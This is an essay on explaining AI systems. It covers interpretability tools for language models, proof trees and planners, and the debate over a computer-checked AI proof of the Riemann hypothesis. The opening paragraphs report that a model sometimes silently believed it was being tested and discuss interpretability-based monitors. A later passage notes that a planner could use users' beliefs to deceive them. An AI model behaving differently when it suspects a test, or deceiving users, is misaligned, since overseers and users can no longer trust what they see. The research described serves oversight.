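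Developers therefore want to read the internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a natural language autoencoder to explain the model's activations in short texts. The texts indicated that the model sometimes thought it was being tested without saying so. Overseers need to know this because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. The researchers supported the finding with independent methods, which was important because they had not trained the tool to give faithful explanations.

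Such tools have done well in exercises where researchers plant a hidden fault in a model and ask an investigator to find it. They did badly in tests by Karvonen and colleagues, in which an AI investigator had to predict whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. The investigator did no better with natural language autoencoders or two other tools than by reading the conversation alone. The translated texts usually mentioned both the true cause and the behaviour, but stated a link between them for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection that a text can identify an internal state without explaining what it does.

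The tools are still improving quickly. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a better version of the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed intermediate results that the model used but hadn't yet written. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a similar technique to follow the concepts behind each token of a chain of thought. They then train a second program to use these concepts to detect where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful.

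Two leading teams have given up full explanations as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving particular safety problems and measuring its progress. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

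Lindsey's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating internal activity into text is proving practical. Investigators already use such methods to work out what led a model to misbehave, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in its products. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

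## Explaining logic programs, plans and computer-checked proofs, 2000–2026

Language models are hard to explain partly because nobody can read most of the steps inside a neural network. Other AI systems take only explicit steps of logic or arithmetic, which a person can check. Their users still need explanations, because a complete list of correct steps may be too long to read or may not address what puzzles them.

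### Proof trees

A logic program consists of facts and rules, and answers a question by looking for a proof. One logic programming system, s(CASP), works backwards from the question, much as MYCIN did. As Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, s(CASP) returns the proof along with the answer. If it can't prove a statement, it returns a proof of the failure.

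Here are four rules, extended from an example in their paper:

```
1. X flies if X is a bird and there is no evidence that X is an exception.
2. X is an exception if X is a penguin.
3. X is an exception if X has a broken wing.
4. X is a bird if X is a penguin.
```

The program also has two facts: Tweety is a bird, and Pengu is a penguin. If a user asks whether each of them flies, the proofs look like this:

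```
Tweety flies (rule 1)
├── Tweety is a bird (fact)
└── no evidence that Tweety is an exception
    ├── no evidence that Tweety is a penguin
    └── no evidence that Tweety has a broken wing

no evidence that Pengu flies (rule 1 fails)
├── Pengu is a bird (rule 4)
│   └── Pengu is a penguin (fact)
└── Pengu is an exception (rule 2)
    └── Pengu is a penguin (fact)
```

MYCIN needed a separate routine to explain a conclusion it had not reached. s(CASP) treats a negative answer as something to prove, so the same method produces both trees. But as in MYCIN, the explanation can stop at the first failed condition. If Pengu also had a broken wing, the second tree would not have to mention it.

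Tweety's tree depends on missing information. Tudor and colleagues distinguish failing to prove a statement from proving it false, and s(CASP) can express both. The distinction is useful because a reader who sees "no evidence that Tweety has a broken wing" can tell that the wing might be worth checking.

Tudor and colleagues call these trees justifications, but the trees are traces like MYCIN's and don't explain why penguins can't fly. The rules that a family of programs called FOLD learns from data don't explain it either. FOLD learns from the example of Tweety that birds fly, and from Pengu that penguins are an exception.

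### Minimal supporting sets

An ontology is a collection of statements about the categories in a subject, such as diseases and parts of the body. A reasoning program derives further statements from it. A large medical ontology has hundreds of thousands of statements, so an editor who notices an absurd conclusion needs help finding its source. An explanation program can supply a minimal supporting set, a group of statements that together yield the conclusion but no longer do so if any one is removed.

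Suppose a small ontology leads to the conclusion that amputating a finger is amputating an arm. It contains six statements:

1. An amputation is an operation.
2. A finger is part of a hand.
3. A hand is part of an arm.
4. An arm is part of the body.
5. An operation on a part is the same operation on the whole.
6. A finger has a nail.

The simplest method removes one statement at a time and checks whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion doesn't follow without statement 1, so the program puts that statement back. It still follows without statements 4 and 6, so the program leaves them out. Statements 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain, and the editor can probably see that 5 is the mistake. Repairing part of a hand counts as repairing the hand, but amputating part of a hand doesn't count as amputating the hand.

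A conclusion can have several minimal supporting sets. If someone had also entered "a finger is part of an arm", that statement would yield the same conclusion together with 1 and 5. Deleting statement 3 would then leave the absurd conclusion in place. To remove it, an editor has to change or delete at least one statement in every set, and statements that appear in all of them, such as 5, are good places to look first.

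The set doesn't have to match the steps the reasoning program took, since the explanation program can find it afterwards by trial and error. Unlike most after-the-fact explanations, it is guaranteed to imply the conclusion, which makes it well suited to finding faults. It is less helpful to someone who can't see how the statements fit together, because it leaves out the steps of the proof.

### Plans that look odd

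A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It may be able to prove that its plan is best, but the proof is no use to someone who starts from different assumptions. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore treat explanation as model reconciliation, in which the planner compares its model of the situation with the user's and reports the differences that make its plan look wrong to the user.

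In an invented example, a delivery company's planner sends a van from the depot to a hospital by the ring road, but the driver would have taken the bridge.

| Route | Driver's model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| bridge | 10 min | closed |
| tunnel | 15 min | too low for the van |
| ring road | 25 min | 35 min, because of roadworks |
| old town | 30 min | closed for a market |

The planner searches for the fewest corrections to the driver's model that would make the ring road the best choice in that model too. If it mentions only the bridge, the driver will expect to take the tunnel, and if it mentions only the tunnel, the driver will still prefer the bridge. Correcting both is enough, so the planner reports that the bridge is closed and the van is too tall for the tunnel. If the driver had asked only "why not the bridge?", the closure would have been a complete answer, as Miller's account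 of contrastive questions suggests.

This short explanation stops working if the driver hears about the roadworks. The ring road then takes 35 minutes in the driver's model and the old town still takes 30, so the plan looks wrong again. The planner could prevent this by mentioning the market as well. Even then, a driver who hasn't heard about the roadworks would expect to arrive ten minutes earlier than they will. The explanation would be true and would make the plan look right, but it would be a poor basis for telling the hospital when to expect the delivery.

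The method also requires the planner to have some idea of what the driver believes. Sreedharan and colleagues devote one chapter to obtaining models of users' beliefs, for instance by assuming that the user is similar to a typical user, and another to cases where the planner and the user lack a common vocabulary. A planner can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by choosing the plan the user expects, which may be sensible if that plan takes only a minute or two longer.

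They warn that a system can use the same knowledge of people's beliefs to deceive them. A planner that knows a driver never checks the tunnel could falsely say it is closed. An honest explanation gives the driver a chance to correct the planner, for example if he crossed the bridge an hour ago and knows that it has reopened.

### Joining learned and symbolic parts

Many tasks need explicit reasoning as well as a learned model, such as one that recognises objects in pictures. In 2018, Preece proposed a design for systems that combine the two. He adapted it from Explainable Expert Systems, which had kept a record of the reasoning behind its advice. The design has a neural network and a set of explicit models of the world. A generator builds both from training data, expert knowledge and a statement of which kinds of explanation the system must provide. Users question a separate module, which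 draws on either the network or the explicit models.

How much this adds depends on what the explicit part contains. For an image classifier explained with LIME, Preece leaves the explicit part empty. In a more ambitious version, experts specify which features are relevant to each label, and developers train the network to rely on those features. Users can then look up which features should matter for a label as well as which ones the network responded to.

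Preece described the design as still largely conceptual, but his group had built some components for judging from traffic cameras whether a road was congested. The system could highlight the parts of a picture that had affected the label a network gave it, show similar training pictures, and run a second network that detected individual cars. If the second network finds 40 cars, that is good evidence that the road is congested, but it doesn't show that the first network based its label on them. Preece accepted that the neural part of his design remained far more opaque than the explicit part.

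Language models have made it much easier to connect the two kinds of system. In the chatbots that Tudor and colleagues describe, a language model translates what the user types into logical statements, s(CASP) reasons with them, and the language model turns the result back into English. In a conversation about *Titanic*, one of these chatbots can suggest *Catch Me If You Can* as the next topic, because it has a rule that two films are related if they share an actor, and Leonardo DiCaprio is in both.

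The language model can also supply facts of its own. In another example, it adds the statement that *Titanic* and a Batman film are related because a hero sacrifices himself for others. A proof that uses this statement is valid, but the program can't explain why the language model linked the films.

The same thing could happen with a loan. Suppose Anna writes to her bank, "I missed one payment in March, but you later agreed that this was your mistake." A language model records only that she missed a payment, and a logic program correctly applies the bank's rules and refuses her. The proof tree faithfully traces the refusal back to the false fact, but it doesn't explain why the language model left out half of her sentence.

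The learned part therefore stays unexplained, but the design turns its output into a statement that someone can check. Anna can see "missed one payment" in the tree and show the bank's apology. This works less well when the statement is, say, "the shadow on this scan is a tumour", because the patient can't check it and most of the difficulty lies in that one step.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

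A computer can check everything a language model contributes to a mathematical proof. Proofs written in the programming language Lean are detailed enough for a small program, called a kernel, to test every step against the rules of logic. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines long, that he had found with the company's model Claude.

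In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis that the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

Alpöge published no readable version. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, he explained that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. He had not yet mastered much of the mathematics himself. Yet a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. They gave four grounds:

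1. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had carefully checked that the wording there was right.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that his code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independent proof checkers had accepted every step. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

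Only the first ground requires anyone to understand mathematics, and then only a short statement. But someone has to understand that statement to confirm that the computer proved the right thing, much as users of an expert system needed to know that its builders had built the right system. If the Lean version had mistakenly covered only zeros in a region where the function has none, it would have been true but worthless, and every checker would still have accepted the proof.

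On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it proves the same theorems and that six kernels accepted it. At 50 lines to a page, it would still fill more than 1,500 pages. An edition meant for people to read is about four times as long.

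### What an explanation adds to a proof

A much smaller theorem shows what the checkers leave out. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*²; for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. A computer can check this by confirming that it holds for *n* = 1 and that adding the next odd number always leads to the next square:

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

This leaves no room for doubt, but a reader may still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. If *n*² dots are arranged in a square, making it one dot wider and taller takes *n* dots along the side, *n* along the top, and one in the corner, which is always an odd number. The picture suggests a similar theorem about cubes, though it doesn't make the first theorem any more certain. A cube grows by layers of 1, 7, 19 and so on, and these add up to cubes: 1 + 7 + 19 = 27. Someone who had seen only the computer's result would have had no reason to look for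 this second theorem.

Within days, people began trying to produce explanations of this kind for the Riemann hypothesis. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. The first establishes an upper limit on certain sums over the prime numbers. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would make the sums exceed this limit. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros on the left. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, so mathematicians studying the proof now know where to concentrate. They could not learn this from Lean's kernel, which would accept the hard step and the easy ones in the same way.

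Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but proves none of them outright, so a reader has to rely on the Lean code for the rest. Such gaps would have left the result in doubt before computer checking, but here they only limit how much of it a reader can understand. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

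### Whether mathematicians should accept proofs they don't understand

The dispute about this began before Alpöge's release. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed the declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argued that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, because people couldn't find a solution without it. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the argument until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that a flood of hastily announced results will halt this process.

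Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that what counts as understanding changes. He points to the classification of finite simple groups, a proof by many people that runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one of them to absorb fully. He expects groups of mathematicians to work out what AI proofs mean, as they have with human proofs. The comparison is fair with respect to length, but each part of the classification had at least one author who had thought it through, whereas there may be parts of an AI's proof that nobody understands at first.

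In an August essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) had already proposed that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it, in the sense that it hasn't yet served its purpose in mathematics. One practical reason he gives is that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully understood the underlying theory.

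If the rule covers releases like Alpöge's, it seems too strict. Rubinstein had a 164-page guide the day after the code appeared, and nobody outside Anthropic could have started on one if Alpöge had waited until he could explain everything. The rule makes more sense for journals and conferences, where a paper takes up referees' time.

Tao also doubts that language models can simply write the missing explanations. He finds that they often spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the new ideas. Better writing might not solve the problem, because a proof can be too smooth. Readers learn where the difficulty is when a human author apologises for a clumsy step or proves a small point with unusual care. Authors can also describe their false starts, while current AI systems reveal little about how they found a proof. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal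 mathematics, reports that Martin Hairer, one of the signatories, rewrites AI-assisted arguments in his own words. This may help, because it is hard to rewrite an argument without understanding it.

To test authors' understanding, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video for each 2027 paper in which an author explains it. Everyone may use AI, but *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. Such authors would be unable to answer basic questions after their talks. *Author Video Instructions* asks for 20 to 30 minutes on the main ideas and difficulties, with the author visible on screen. The presentation must not be AI-generated.

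The videos are only for the reviewers, so they don't help the rest of the field understand the results. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but may reject a paper because of a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A correct and important result could be rejected because its author speaks badly, while another author might get through by reading an AI-written script. A few live questions would expose the second author more reliably, but the organisers expected at least 1,200 papers, and 20 minutes for each would take at least 400 hours.
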